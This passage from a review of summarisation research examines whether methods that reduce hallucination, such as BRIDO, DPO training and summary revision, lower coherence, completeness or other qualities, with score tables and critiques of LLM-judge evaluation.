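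N is the number of candidates, and α sets the influence of the reference. At α = 0 the reference has no effect, at α = 1 it counts as one more candidate, and as α grows without limit the ranking becomes the same as BRIO's.

The reasoning is that if a fact can be worked out from the article, most candidates should get it right, whereas there are many ways to get it wrong. A particular hallucination should therefore appear in only a few candidates, and those candidates will resemble the rest less. In a made-up example, there are three one-line candidates for the Eiffel Tower article, which says the tower will close for two days, and the reference wrongly reads "The tower will close for a week". The table uses ROUGE-1, which here is the share of the seven words that match.

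| Candidate | Score by similarity to the other candidates | Score by similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| The tower will close for two days | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| The tower will shut for two days | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| The tower will close for a week | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The hallucinated candidate ranks first when candidates are scored against the reference and last when they are scored by agreement with each other. Scoring by agreement also penalizes the second candidate for the word "shut", although it is accurate. ROUGE measures shared wording, so agreement between candidates rewards common phrasing as well as common facts.

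Lee and colleagues present the minority idea as a conjecture and test it only through the scores of the finished summariser. The idea could fail when the errors are not random. All the candidates come from one model, and if that model has learned from XSum references to add a first name that the article omits, most of its candidates may add the same name, leaving the accurate ones in the minority. Lee and colleagues suggest that a future version could take its candidates from several models, which would make shared errors less likely.

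The BRIDO paper also considered ranking the candidates with G-Eval or QAFactEval, but rejected this because it would take more computation and could pass on the scorer's errors. Leaving them out strengthens the paper's evidence, because BRIDO's training never used G-Eval and so could not teach the model to aim for high G-Eval scores.

### The reported gains

Lee and colleagues started from the same summarisation models as BRIO: BART for CNN/DailyMail and PEGASUS for XSum. With GPT-4 as the judge, they used the consistency rating to measure hallucination and the average of the four ratings to measure overall quality.

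The first version of BRIDO ranked candidates by agreement alone. Lee and colleagues then adjusted the diversity penalty, which controls how much the candidates differ. Too little diversity makes hallucinations too rare for the model to learn to avoid them, while too much lowers the candidates' quality. Finally, they added the reference back to the ranking with α = 31. With 32 candidates, this gives the reference as much influence as the other 31 candidates combined.

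On XSum, the final version scored 3.91 for consistency, against 3.68 for BRIO, a gain of 6.25 per cent. On CNN/DailyMail it scored 4.62 against 4.45, a gain of 3.82 per cent. Its average score was also higher than BRIO's, at 3.54 against 3.37 on XSum and 4.02 against 3.91 on CNN/DailyMail. The first version's averages had been higher than BRIO's too, and Lee and colleagues had already concluded from that version that the method reduces hallucination "without any degradation in summarization ability".

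The paper gives BRIO's consistency score on XSum as 3.68 in one table and 3.70 in another. Using the higher figure would reduce BRIDO's gain over BRIO to 5.7 per cent. The difference of 0.02 matters little for that comparison, but it is as large as the gap between the two best versions of BRIDO on XSum.

Lee and colleagues produced the scores with a single prompt that has the judge rate coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order, whereas the standard G-Eval procedure rates each quality in a separate run. All four ratings share one list of evaluation steps, which follows the original consistency prompt, so no step is specific to coherence or fluency. An earlier rating may also influence a later one, so the other ratings could rise partly because consistency did. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) prints a similar four-part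 prompt with two safeguards, an instruction to evaluate each metric independently and a written analysis before each score.

### What the average contains

The average of the four ratings is weak evidence about the other three qualities because it includes consistency. If a method raises consistency by 0.2 and changes nothing else, the average rises by 0.05. So if the average stays the same while consistency rises, at least one of the other ratings fell.

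If the average is a plain mean of the four ratings, some arithmetic recovers the part that matters. Multiplying the average by four gives the total, and subtracting consistency leaves the sum of coherence, fluency and relevance:

sum of the other three = 4 × average − consistency

The table applies this to Lee and colleagues' scores. The last row is a control in which they used BRIDO's other settings but ranked candidates by the reference alone, as BRIO does.

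| System | XSum consistency | XSum average | XSum other three | CNN/DailyMail consistency | CNN/DailyMail average | CNN/DailyMail other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS or BART | 3.62 | 3.31 | 9.62 | 4.42 | 3.82 | 10.86 |
| BRIO | 3.68 | 3.37 | 9.80 | 4.45 | 3.91 | 11.19 |
| BRIDO, first version | 3.80 | 3.47 | 10.08 | 4.55 | 3.93 | 11.17 |
| BRIDO, adjusted diversity | 3.89 | 3.56 | 10.35 | 4.58 | 3.95 | 11.22 |
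| BRIDO, final version | 3.91 | 3.54 | 10.25 | 4.62 | 4.02 | 11.46 |
| Control: ranking by reference only | 3.77 | 3.46 | 10.07 | 4.52 | 3.97 | 11.36 |

On CNN/DailyMail, the first version of BRIDO has a higher average rating than BRIO, but the whole increase came from consistency. Its other three ratings add up to 11.17, against 11.19 for BRIO, which is no change within rounding. The published figures have two decimal places, so each sum could be off by up to 0.025 and the difference between two sums by up to 0.05. These results are compatible with the claim that consistency improved without lowering quality, but the higher average does not show that the summaries got better in any other way.

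The final version does better. Its other three ratings total 0.27 more than BRIO's on CNN/DailyMail and 0.45 more on XSum, differences too large for rounding to explain. By these figures, consistency and the other qualities rose together, which is the paper's best support for the view.

Some of the smaller steps, however, raised consistency but lowered the other ratings. On XSum, restoring the reference raised consistency from 3.89 to 3.91 and lowered the average from 3.56 to 3.54, so the other three ratings lost 0.10 in total. Lee and colleagues chose the setting with the higher consistency. On CNN/DailyMail, the version with adjusted diversity scored 0.06 higher than the control on consistency but 0.14 lower on the other three.

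The control ranks candidates in the same way as BRIO, but its consistency scores are already higher, at 3.77 on XSum and 4.52 on CNN/DailyMail. The final version improves on the control by 0.14 and 0.10, and on BRIO by 0.23 and 0.17. Roughly 60 per cent of the improvement over BRIO therefore came from the new ranking, and the rest from other changes in the training settings.

Even these smaller gains may be overstated, since Lee and colleagues picked the final settings by their G-Eval scores and then reported the same scores as the result. On CNN/DailyMail, the five diversity settings they tried scored between 4.51 and 4.58 with no clear pattern. Giving the reference a small weight then lowered consistency to 4.53, and a large weight raised it to 4.62. Differences of this size look partly like noise, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be higher than the true value. Scoring the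 chosen version again on new articles would correct for this.

The sum of the other three ratings can rise while one of them falls. The paper reports only the average, so suppose for illustration that BRIO's 11.19 consisted of 4.20 for coherence, 2.80 for fluency and 4.19 for relevance, and that the final version's 11.46 consisted of 4.50, 2.55 and 4.41. Fluency would have dropped by 0.25, which is 12.5 per cent of the range of its 1-to-3 scale. Coherence and relevance would have gained 7.5 and 5.5 per cent of the range of their 1-to-5 scales. If all three scales had the same length, the gains and the loss would almost cancel out. The shorter fluency scale makes a loss of fluency look smaller in the average than it is. Reporting the four ratings separately would show whether any of them fell.

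### A second scorer disagrees

Lee and colleagues also scored the summaries with QAFactEval, the question-answering scorer. One of its measures rates how well the answers match, up to 5. On CNN/DailyMail, BART scored highest on this measure with 4.55, followed by the first version of BRIDO with 4.39 and BRIO with 4.07. On G-Eval, though, that version of BRIDO came first, BRIO second and BART last. On XSum, BRIDO was slightly ahead of PEGASUS on three of QAFactEval's four measures and slightly behind on the other, and BRIO was last on all four.

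G-Eval and QAFactEval also give opposite results on whether the last step in BRIDO's development reduced hallucination. On CNN/DailyMail, bringing back the reference raised G-Eval's consistency score from 4.58 to 4.62 but lowered the QAFactEval score from 4.42 to 4.22.

Lee and colleagues attribute BART's lead to QAFactEval's bias towards copied text, and BART does copy much more than BRIO. But a summariser that rewords more also has more chances to make mistakes, so BART's summaries could really be more consistent. The ranking fits both explanations. People could test them by comparing a sample of the summaries with their articles, but Lee and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work. They expect it to agree with G-Eval because earlier studies found a good correlation between the two. In G-Eval's own tests on SummEval, that correlation was about 0.51 for the consistency of individual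 summaries, which is low enough that human evaluation could easily give a different result.

The disagreement also affects the motivation for BRIDO. Lee and colleagues argue that imitating the references is harmful because the references contain hallucinations. QAFactEval scores support this on CNN/DailyMail, where the references get 3.46 and BART gets 4.55. But G-Eval, Lee and colleagues' main measure, scores the two almost equally, at 4.43 and 4.42. On XSum, it scores the references higher than PEGASUS (3.70 against 3.62), even though human annotators in Maynez and colleagues' study marked hallucinations in most XSum references. Either PEGASUS hallucinates even more than the references, or G-Eval misses many of the hallucinations that people notice. If G-Eval misses them, its scores for BRIDO are less reliable too.

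### Methods that report consistency alone

Some recent work reports a gain in consistency but no results for other qualities, which leaves open whether those qualities got worse. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, had four open LLMs summarise news articles and chat conversations, then used GPT-4o to mark the hallucinated words. With the resulting training set of about 112,000 summaries, they compared three ways of training a model to avoid the marked words against a baseline trained only on summaries with no marked words.

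Unlikelihood training was the steadiest of the three methods. It lowers the probability of each marked word and raises the probability of the words in clean summaries. With Llama 3.1 8B, it raised G-Eval's consistency score from 4.73 to 4.80 on CNN/DailyMail, from 4.59 to 4.70 on XSum and from 4.58 to 4.75 on the chat conversations. AlignScore, which estimates how well the source supports a text, also rose in all three cases. BARTScore fell on the conversations, but Huang and colleagues discounted the drop because training that lowers word probabilities may also lower a score calculated from them.

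GPT-4o was both the annotator and the G-Eval judge in this study. A model that learns to avoid what GPT-4o marks as a hallucination will do well when GPT-4o scores it, whether or not people would agree. The AlignScore results make this less of a concern because AlignScore was not used in training.

Huang and colleagues report no scores for coherence, fluency or relevance, although their observations of gradient ascent show why such scores matter. Gradient ascent, the simplest of the three methods, reverses the usual training on the marked words so that the model learns to avoid them. It reduced hallucination slightly when the marked words had a weight of 0.01, but at higher weights it eventually destroyed the model's ability to write coherent text. A consistency score alone may not reveal where this damage begins.

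### Methods that report several qualities

*AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) describes a system that summarises medical notes without training a model. The system selects the most relevant sentences, drafts a summary, looks for statements that the notes do not support, and rewrites them until there is little left to fix. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters then rates each summary from 1 to 5 on four separate qualities, including hallucination, for which lower is better.

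On hospital notes, AgenticSum improved on a plain Llama 3.2 3B in three of the four scores. Hallucination fell from 2.11 to 1.88, factual consistency rose from 3.79 to 4.01 and completeness rose from 3.25 to 3.43. Coherence fell from 4.38 to 3.88, the largest change. On a second dataset, built from doctor-patient conversations, coherence fell from 4.38 to 4.23 while the other three scores again improved. Some loss of coherence might be expected, because AgenticSum rewrites individual statements in a finished draft.

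Averaging the ratings would have hidden the half-point drop in coherence. With the hallucination score reversed so that higher is better, the mean on the hospital notes is 3.83 for the plain model and 3.86 for AgenticSum, so overall quality would seem to have improved slightly. The average also counts hallucination twice, because the factual consistency rating measures almost the same thing.

Piya and Beheshti's human evaluation supports the gain in consistency but did not test the loss of coherence, since nobody rated how well the summaries read. They showed 23 people three medical notes, each with a draft and a revised summary, and asked which summary contained more hallucinations and how severe they were. Average severity fell from about 4 to about 2 on a 5-point scale for all three notes. The evaluation was small, and all three drafts contained hallucinations.

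In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models using artificial hallucinations. They had an LLM corrupt good summaries by replacing names and other details with false ones and adding unsupported material. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, to train each model to prefer the original summaries. GPT-4o measured consistency by splitting each summary into statements and calculating the share that the source supports. It also rated completeness, relevance, fluency and coherence from 1 to 5. The table shows each score before and after training.

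| Model size (parameters) | Consistency | Completeness | Relevance | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 → 0.77 | 2.57 → 2.66 | 3.18 → 3.19 | 3.92 → 3.91 | 3.60 → 3.56 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 → 0.86 | 3.22 → 3.20 | 3.71 → 3.81 | 4.45 → 4.44 | 4.30 → 4.23 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 → 0.93 | 3.30 → 3.43 | 4.23 → 4.09 | 4.68 → 4.71 | 4.53 → 4.48 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 → 0.96 | 3.30 → 3.80 | 4.24 → 4.39 | 4.73 → 4.85 | 4.60 → 4.73 |

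The 7-billion-parameter model improved on every measure. The smaller models gained more consistency but each lost a little coherence, and the 3-billion-parameter model also lost some relevance. These losses were at most 0.14 on a 5-point scale, so the trade-off was slight.

The gains in the other qualities need some caution, because GPT-4o rated them by comparing each summary with the reference. The training used the references as its preferred summaries, so a model could score higher for completeness by learning to choose the same facts as the reference writers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the references, without artificial hallucinations, raised the 7-billion model's completeness to 3.79 and its consistency to 0.96, almost the same as with DPO.

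Lakara and colleagues rank their models by a balanced score, the average of consistency and completeness after rescaling completeness to a maximum of 1. They introduced it because longer summaries tended to score lower for consistency, so a very short summary could score well while containing almost no information. The balanced score guards against that, but it leaves out coherence, the quality that declined in the smaller models.

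### Evidence from human raters

*Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for the view because people checked the summaries. Song and colleagues had 13 models summarise articles, reports, meetings and conversations, and used a larger LLM to score the summaries for consistency, completeness and conciseness. They then used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on about 92,000 pairs, each containing a good summary and a clearly worse one of the same text.

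Three annotators then examined summaries of 70 texts from each model. The share of sentences that the source supported rose from 0.902 to 0.980. Completeness rose from 0.636 to 0.697 and conciseness from 0.784 to 0.959. The trained model also scored higher on all three measures than the untrained Llama 3 70B, which is nearly ten times larger. A measure of new wording hardly changed, from 0.696 to 0.691, so the gains did not come from copying.

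The quality of the judge used in training mattered a great deal. When Song and colleagues replaced the detailed scores with a single 1-to-5 rating from a small judge, Llama 3 8B, human annotators found that consistency fell from 0.902 to 0.868, while completeness and conciseness rose. The average of the three scores would have risen from 0.774 to 0.787, even though the model hallucinated more.

Yun, Oh and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result in *ReFeed* by revising finished summaries. Their model receives a text, a summary and a list of faults in consistency, completeness and conciseness, reasons about the faults together and writes a new version. Scores from GPT-4o rose from 78.0 to 82.7 per cent for consistency, from 46.4 to 60.0 for completeness and from 76.4 to 83.4 for conciseness. A human evaluation showed the same trend.

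Yun and colleagues kept a training example only if the revised summary was fully consistent and had improved on consistency, completeness and conciseness, so the model never saw a revision that fixed a hallucination by deleting an important fact. Song and colleagues selected their training pairs by the average of the three scores. Both results show that consistency can rise together with the other two qualities when the training rewards all three. Neither study measured coherence or fluency in these comparisons. Song and colleagues left them out because LLMs already do well on both, but AgenticSum's drop in coherence suggests that revision can hurt this performance.

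## The view that better consistency costs quality

Other researchers expect a summariser that hallucinates less to get worse in some other way, because the easiest ways to avoid errors also make a summary less useful. A summariser that copies the sentence "The Eiffel Tower will close on Monday and Tuesday while workers repair a lift" cannot get the facts wrong, but it has not condensed or combined anything. A summariser can also write less. If the article also covers refunds, a summary that leaves them out cannot make a mistake about them. Or it can keep the length and drop details it might get wrong. "The Eiffel Tower will close briefly for repairs" cannot give the wrong days because it does not name any.

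Whether shorter summaries get higher consistency scores depends on how the score is calculated. Suppose each statement a summariser writes independently has a 5 per cent chance of being unsupported. About 19 per cent of its four-statement summaries will contain at least one error, compared with 10 per cent of its two-statement summaries. A judge that checks whether a summary contains any error would therefore pass more of the two-statement summaries. A score based on the share of supported statements would average 95 per cent for both lengths. Shortening the summaries would raise that score only if the summariser left out the statements it was most likely to get wrong.

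### Copying and rewording

The early evidence for a trade-off concerned copying. Dreyer and colleagues made the same summariser copy more or less and asked people to judge the results. They did this without retraining, by changing how the program searches for a summary. For every run of words that a candidate summary copies from the article, the program multiplies the candidate's probability by a discount:

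discount = 2^(−n²/h²)

Here n is the length of the copied run and h sets the strength of the penalty. At h = 4, a copied run of four words halves the probability, and a run of eight words divides it by 16. Two separate four-word runs divide it by only 4, so the penalty falls mainly on long copied passages. Using the inverse of the discount rewards copying instead.

Dreyer and colleagues applied this to versions of BART for several news datasets. For each setting, they randomly picked one sentence from each of 600 summaries and asked three people whether it was consistent with the article. The table gives the results for two datasets. Higher scores on the abstractiveness scale described earlier mean less shared wording.

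| Setting | CNN/DailyMail abstractiveness | CNN/DailyMail consistency | XSum abstractiveness | XSum consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for copying (h = 2) | 9.7 | 94.8 | 74.5 | 51.7 |
| No adjustment | 17.6 | 91.2 | 80.8 | 45.3 |
| Mild penalty (h = 4) | 43.5 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 43.7 |
| Strong penalty (h = 2) | 70.8 | 76.7 | 88.3 | 40.7 |

On both CNN/DailyMail and XSum, consistency fell each time the summaries became more abstractive, but copying explains only part of the difference between the datasets. Dreyer and colleagues used a trend line for each model to estimate its consistency at 50 per cent abstractiveness. The CNN/DailyMail model scored 84.4 per cent and the XSum model 56.7 per cent, so the training data mattered a great deal even when the amount of rewording was the same. Results on Multi-News, where each summary covers several articles, suggest why. A model that saw the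 first 800 words of each group of articles reached 68.9 per cent, while one that saw only 500 words reached 64.4 per cent. The shorter input leaves out text that the reference summaries still draw on, so the model learns to write things that are not in its input.

Dreyer and colleagues also had people compare BART's normal summaries with those written under the mild penalty, for informativeness and coherence. On CNN/DailyMail, where BART normally copies most, people preferred the reworded summaries, so the loss of about four points of consistency did come with some gain in quality. On XSum they preferred the normal summaries, which were also slightly more consistent. The results for Multi-News were mixed.

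A system can score well on consistency merely by copying, so Dreyer and colleagues propose comparing systems on a combined score, (2 × consistency + abstractiveness) ÷ 3. On CNN/DailyMail, an older system that copies almost everything beat BART on consistency, 92.5 to 91.2, but had a lower combined score, 63.5 to 66.4. They acknowledge that there is no correct weight for consistency, but the older system would come out ahead only if consistency counted about nine times as much as abstractiveness.

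By 2024 the link between rewording and hallucination had weakened. In *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) had people check 2,025 summaries by nine models. The source texts ranged from news and government reports to booking conversations and science fiction, and were chosen because they had already caused at least one of the models to hallucinate, according to an LLM-based check. The correlation between a summary's consistency and its share of new wording was −0.24 for two older and smaller models, BART and Flan-T5, and −0.14 for four open LLMs. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 it was 0.05, which is not significantly different from zero.

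Even the largest of these correlations is weak, since rewording accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the older models' consistency. The correlation for the proprietary models may be near zero because they reword without introducing errors, or because they make so few errors that their consistency scores vary too little to show a correlation. Their average consistency scores were all between 96.2 and 97.4 per cent.

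Those models may still show a different trade-off, between consistency and completeness. Claude 2.1 was the most consistent of the nine, at 97.4 per cent, but its completeness was only 50.4. GPT-4 Turbo scored 96.8 for consistency and 66.3 for completeness. If caution explains the difference, it raised Claude 2.1's consistency by 0.6 points and lowered its completeness by about 16. Across all nine models, though, ability mattered more than caution. Flan-T5 had the lowest consistency, 80.4, and almost the lowest completeness, 34.1.

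### Training on consistency alone

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) ran a more direct test in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*. They trained four models only to be more consistent, then asked a judge which summaries were better overall.

The method needs only source texts. For each text, the model writes two very similar summaries. The first comes from beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial summaries at every step and returns the best one. The second is either the runner-up from the same search or comes from greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step. Because the two summaries share most of their wording, a difference in their consistency scores is less likely to reflect a difference in style.

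Two automatic scorers then rate both summaries. SBERTScore measures how close in meaning each summary sentence is to the most similar source sentence, and SummaC estimates whether the source entails the summary. Neither is very reliable, so Ye and colleagues keep a pair only if both scorers prefer the same summary. This removed 27 to 37 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model and dataset. They then train the model on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimisation.

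The filter mattered most for BART on XSum, where it raised the AlignScore from 78.5 to 86.6 when training used both SBERTScore's and SummaC's preferences. Training on SBERTScore's preferences alone gave 71.4, and training on SummaC's alone gave 79.7. But for GPT-J, an older open model, the filter lowered the score on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts, from 95.6 to 93.7.

One baseline was model-based preference optimisation (MPO), Choi and colleagues' 2024 method. MPO assumes, without scoring the summaries, that the beam-search summary in each pair is the more consistent one. This is true on average but often wrong for a particular pair, especially when the summaries are nearly alike. When BART was trained on pairs of beam-search and greedy summaries of XSum articles, MPO lowered its AlignScore from 61.9 to 36.3, while Ye and colleagues' method raised it to 86.1. MPO works better when the summaries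 are very different, and with pairs of one beam-search and one randomly sampled summary it reached 66.4, against 72.0 for Ye and colleagues' method.

Ye and colleagues measured overall quality with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For each of 500 texts drawn at random from each dataset, the judge chose between the trained model's summary and a baseline's. The table lists the gain in AlignScore over the supervised baseline and the win rate, which is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the trained model's summary.

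| Model | XSum AlignScore | Gain | Win rate | TL;DR AlignScore | Gain | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 → 86.6 | +24.7 | 51.4% | 84.9 → 94.2 | +9.3 | 47.2% |
| GPT-J | 59.7 → 75.8 | +16.1 | 44.2% | 89.6 → 93.8 | +4.2 | 46.8% |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 86.1 → 88.7 | +2.6 | 42.0% | 91.4 → 93.5 | +2.1 | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 82.5 → 83.2 | +0.7 | 39.0% | 89.1 → 90.9 | +1.8 | 40.8% |

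Seven of the eight win rates are below 50 per cent, which supports the view that better consistency lowers quality. With 500 pairs, the sampling error is about ±4 points, so BART's 51.4 per cent is a tie, as are BART's and GPT-J's results on TL;DR, while the other five results are real losses. Neighbouring models in the table are too close to rank with confidence, but the 12-point gap between BART and DeepSeek on XSum is much too large to be chance.

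On both datasets, ranking the models by consistency gain gives the same order as ranking them by win rate. If consistency were traded for quality at a fixed rate, the order would be reversed. BART gained 24.7 points on XSum with no loss of preference, whereas DeepSeek gained 0.7 points and lost 61 per cent of its comparisons.

One explanation is that the training may have made all four models leave out detail, which lowered the judge's scores, while also removing errors, which raised them. BART made the most errors before the training, so it had the most to gain from their removal. The results fit this explanation, but only separate scores for completeness and consistency could confirm it.

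Ye and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the lower quality. They asked the judge to explain its choices and counted the most common words in the explanations. The main reason for preferring a baseline was that its summaries had more detail, and they conclude that their models reduced the risk of error by leaving out detail. This evidence is indirect, because an LLM's stated reason for a choice may not be the real cause. The prompt also asked the judge for the summary that best covered the most important points without irrelevant detail. It mentioned faithfulness only as a way to choose between two poor summaries, so a large gain in consistency could easily have had little effect on the verdict.

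Ye and colleagues also suggest that supervised training on human-written summaries makes the baselines more fluent or informative. That could apply to BART and GPT-J, but not easily to LLaMA and DeepSeek, which had the biggest losses in quality. They did not train these two models on the task beforehand, so the baseline for each seems to be the released model with a prompt.

The gains in AlignScore also call for some caution. Neither AlignScore nor FactCC was used in training, and both rose for every model. But a copied sentence gets the highest SBERTScore, and entailment scorers, including AlignScore, tend to give higher scores to copied text, so some of BART's gain may come from closer copying. A measure of new wording or a human check of the summaries would have settled this.

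In comparisons with other baselines, the judge sometimes preferred the more consistent summaries and sometimes did not. The new method had higher AlignScores than MPO and won more than half of the comparisons for all four models on both datasets. On TL;DR, Ye and colleagues also compared it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to write what people prefer overall. BART's AlignScore after that training was 73.1, 21 points lower than with the new method, yet the judge preferred the summaries from the model trained on human feedback in about 60 per cent of pairs. Ye and colleagues note that ChatGPT was also trained on human preferences, which earlier work had found to underweight factual errors.

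### Shorter summaries

Ye and colleagues' models seem to have left out detail as a side effect of training, but a user can get a similar result by asking for a shorter summary. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, report that simple constraints such as length limits reduced unfaithful output by up to 30 per cent without retraining. However, shorter summaries would contain fewer errors even if the model made errors at the same rate.

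Shorter summaries also cover less. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (Liu, Ding and Henao, 2026) measures the trade-off between completeness and conciseness in 13,348 summaries, using two LLM-based scorers. FineSurE matches a list of key facts to the sentences of a summary, and G-Eval+ is a version of G-Eval that rates individual sentences. Liu and colleagues dropped the summaries with perfect or zero scores on both qualities and kept those that scored above a threshold on at least one. As the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the average Spearman correlation between completeness and conciseness went from −0.04 to −0.85 with FineSurE and from −0.19 to −0.95 with G-Eval+.

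Much of this pattern comes from the filter. A summary can pass by being very complete, whatever its conciseness score, or by being very concise, whatever its completeness score, so among the summaries that pass, a high score on one quality tends to go with a lower score on the other. Two unrelated scores, spread evenly between 0 and 1, would have a correlation of −0.33 after this filter at a threshold of 0.5 and −0.67 at 0.9. Real scores are not spread evenly, so the comparison is rough, but a steep fall in the correlation is not by itself evidence of a trade-off.

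The same paper has better evidence from prompting one model in different ways. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to put completeness first, it scored 0.73 for completeness and 0.52 for conciseness. When they asked it to put conciseness first, it scored 0.57 for completeness and 0.76 for conciseness. With the same change, Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.61 for completeness and rose from 0.45 to 0.66 for conciseness. These averages leave out summaries that were perfect on both measures, but they show a clear trade-off.

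When Liu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 for concise summaries, its FineSurE consistency score stayed at 0.83, but its G-Eval consistency rating fell from 3.50 to 2.87. Its G-Eval ratings for coherence, fluency and relevance fell too. So G-Eval may give a short summary a lower consistency rating even when a sentence-by-sentence check does not find more errors.

These G-Eval ratings are hard to interpret because the average fluency scores were 0.84 and 0.44, while the standard scale starts at 1. The calculation must have differed from the usual one, perhaps by not rescaling the probabilities of the permitted answers to sum to 1. Without that rescaling, a lower score could partly reflect a lower total probability of those answers rather than a worse rating.

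### Models that include more

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, seem to make the opposite trade-off. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had 28 LLMs summarise 1,800 conversations, including everyday chats, customer service calls, medical consultations, meetings and screenplays. The prompt asked for a summary and gave no instructions about length or accuracy.

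An LLM that was not among the 28 scored the summaries. For consistency, it split each summary into short factual statements and checked each one against the conversation. For completeness and conciseness, it compared the summary with a list of key facts. The table compares models with and without reasoning. The first four rows compare the same model in two modes, and the last two compare different models from the same company.

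| Model (without → with reasoning) | Completeness | Conciseness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 59.8 → 68.9 | 76.9 → 83.6 | 95.3 → 93.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 57.3 → 61.7 | 81.4 → 85.8 | 95.5 → 95.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.2 → 60.0 | 77.6 → 81.6 | 94.2 → 93.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.9 → 56.8 | 76.6 → 81.3 | 92.9 → 92.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 60.1 → 71.7 | 75.8 → 83.4 | 96.2 → 95.7 |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 59.6 → 81.7 | 76.1 → 80.5 | 96.3 → 96.4 |

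(Zhou and colleagues' results table gives DeepSeek-R1 an overall consistency of 95.3, but their text gives 95.7, which is also the average of its scores for the six types of conversation.)

Reasoning raised completeness and conciseness in every pair but never clearly raised consistency. Consistency fell most for Qwen3-235B, whose share of unsupported statements rose from 4.7 to 6.1 per cent, an increase of about 30 per cent. The average of its three scores still rose from 77.3 to 82.1.

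Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves the choice of content but increases the risk of hallucination. The evidence for the increased risk is weak. Four of the six changes in consistency are half a point or less in either direction, and GLM-4.6 did not change. The difference between the two DeepSeek models is statistically significant, but the significance test does not account for the scorer's mistakes. Against human labels, the scorer had a balanced accuracy of 87 per cent (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported statements). Errors at that rate could shift a half-point difference if the scorer makes more mistakes on one model's style of writing.

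The results also show that the trade-off does not hold strictly across models. GPT-5 had both the highest completeness and the highest consistency of all 28 models. Completeness and conciseness, which moved in opposite directions when Liu and colleagues changed the prompt, rose together in all six pairs. A model that is better at picking out what matters can cover more key facts and waste less space, whereas an instruction to be brief only changes how much the same model leaves out.

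### Improving several qualities at once

If the conflict comes from training or prompting for one quality at a time, aiming for several together may resolve it. Liu and colleagues did this for completeness and conciseness. They trained models with a ranking penalty like BRIO's, ranking candidate summaries by the sum of the two scores. An additional penalty pushed the ratio of the scores in the direction the prompt specified.

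Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's completeness from 0.70 to 0.75 and its conciseness from 0.69 to 0.85 when the prompt asked for balance. G-Eval's consistency rating was 3.29 before training and 3.38 after, so consistency did not fall by that measure. The trained model could also still follow instructions. When five people compared summaries written under different prompts, 85 per cent of their choices of the more complete summary matched the prompt.

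A summariser trained on several qualities without this control can end up with a fixed trade-off between them. Liu and colleagues tested the Llama 3 model that Song and colleagues had trained on consistency, completeness and conciseness together. With the balanced prompt, it scored 0.68 for completeness and 0.97 for conciseness. When the prompt prioritised completeness, it scored 0.63 on that quality, below the 0.73 of Llama 3.1 without this training. Completeness had risen in Song and colleagues' human evaluation, so the gain seems to depend on the prompt and the comparison model.

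A summariser can also improve without any training. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, had a model write several summaries of each text and built a new one from their sentences. A program scores each sentence for relevance and support in the source, penalises repetition, picks up to a set number of sentences, and arranges them in the order of the matching source passages. It uses the full number whenever it has enough candidates, so it cannot score well just by including fewer sentences.

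On CNN/DailyMail, this raised the AlignScore of BART's summaries from 91.6 to 94.6 but lowered their ROUGE-1 score from 44.1 to 39.2. In 100 blind comparisons, covering summaries by BART and Llama 3 8B, annotators preferred the assembled summary 61 times and the ordinary one 26 times. In the other 13, they saw no difference or were unsure. Using ROUGE to measure quality therefore suggests a trade-off that the annotators' preferences don't support.

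The annotators also rated the assembled summaries higher for consistency (4.47 against 4.03 on a 5-point scale), relevance (4.34 against 3.71) and conciseness (4.22 against 3.33). Only coherence was lower, at 4.36 against 4.42, which is plausible for a text made of sentences from different drafts. Each pair had only one annotator, so we can't check how much annotators agree, and the 0.06 gap in coherence could be chance.

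Revising finished summaries shows the conflict most clearly, because a researcher can change the feedback alone. Yun and colleagues did this in experiments on ReFeed, their revision method. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of faults in each summary and asked it to write a better version. The table shows how the average scores changed, in percentage points, depending on which faults were listed. The last two rows are earlier revision methods that correct only consistency.

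| Revision | Consistency | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency faults only | +2.7 | −0.5 | +4.0 |
| Completeness faults only | +2.4 | +15.6 | +2.6 |
| Conciseness faults only | −1.3 | −2.2 | +9.9 |
| All three in one prompt | +2.1 | +9.6 | +7.2 |
| ReFeed | +4.7 | +13.6 | +7.0 |
| DCR | +3.2 | −3.6 | +0.3 |
| ACUEval | +2.8 | −2.6 | +5.5 |

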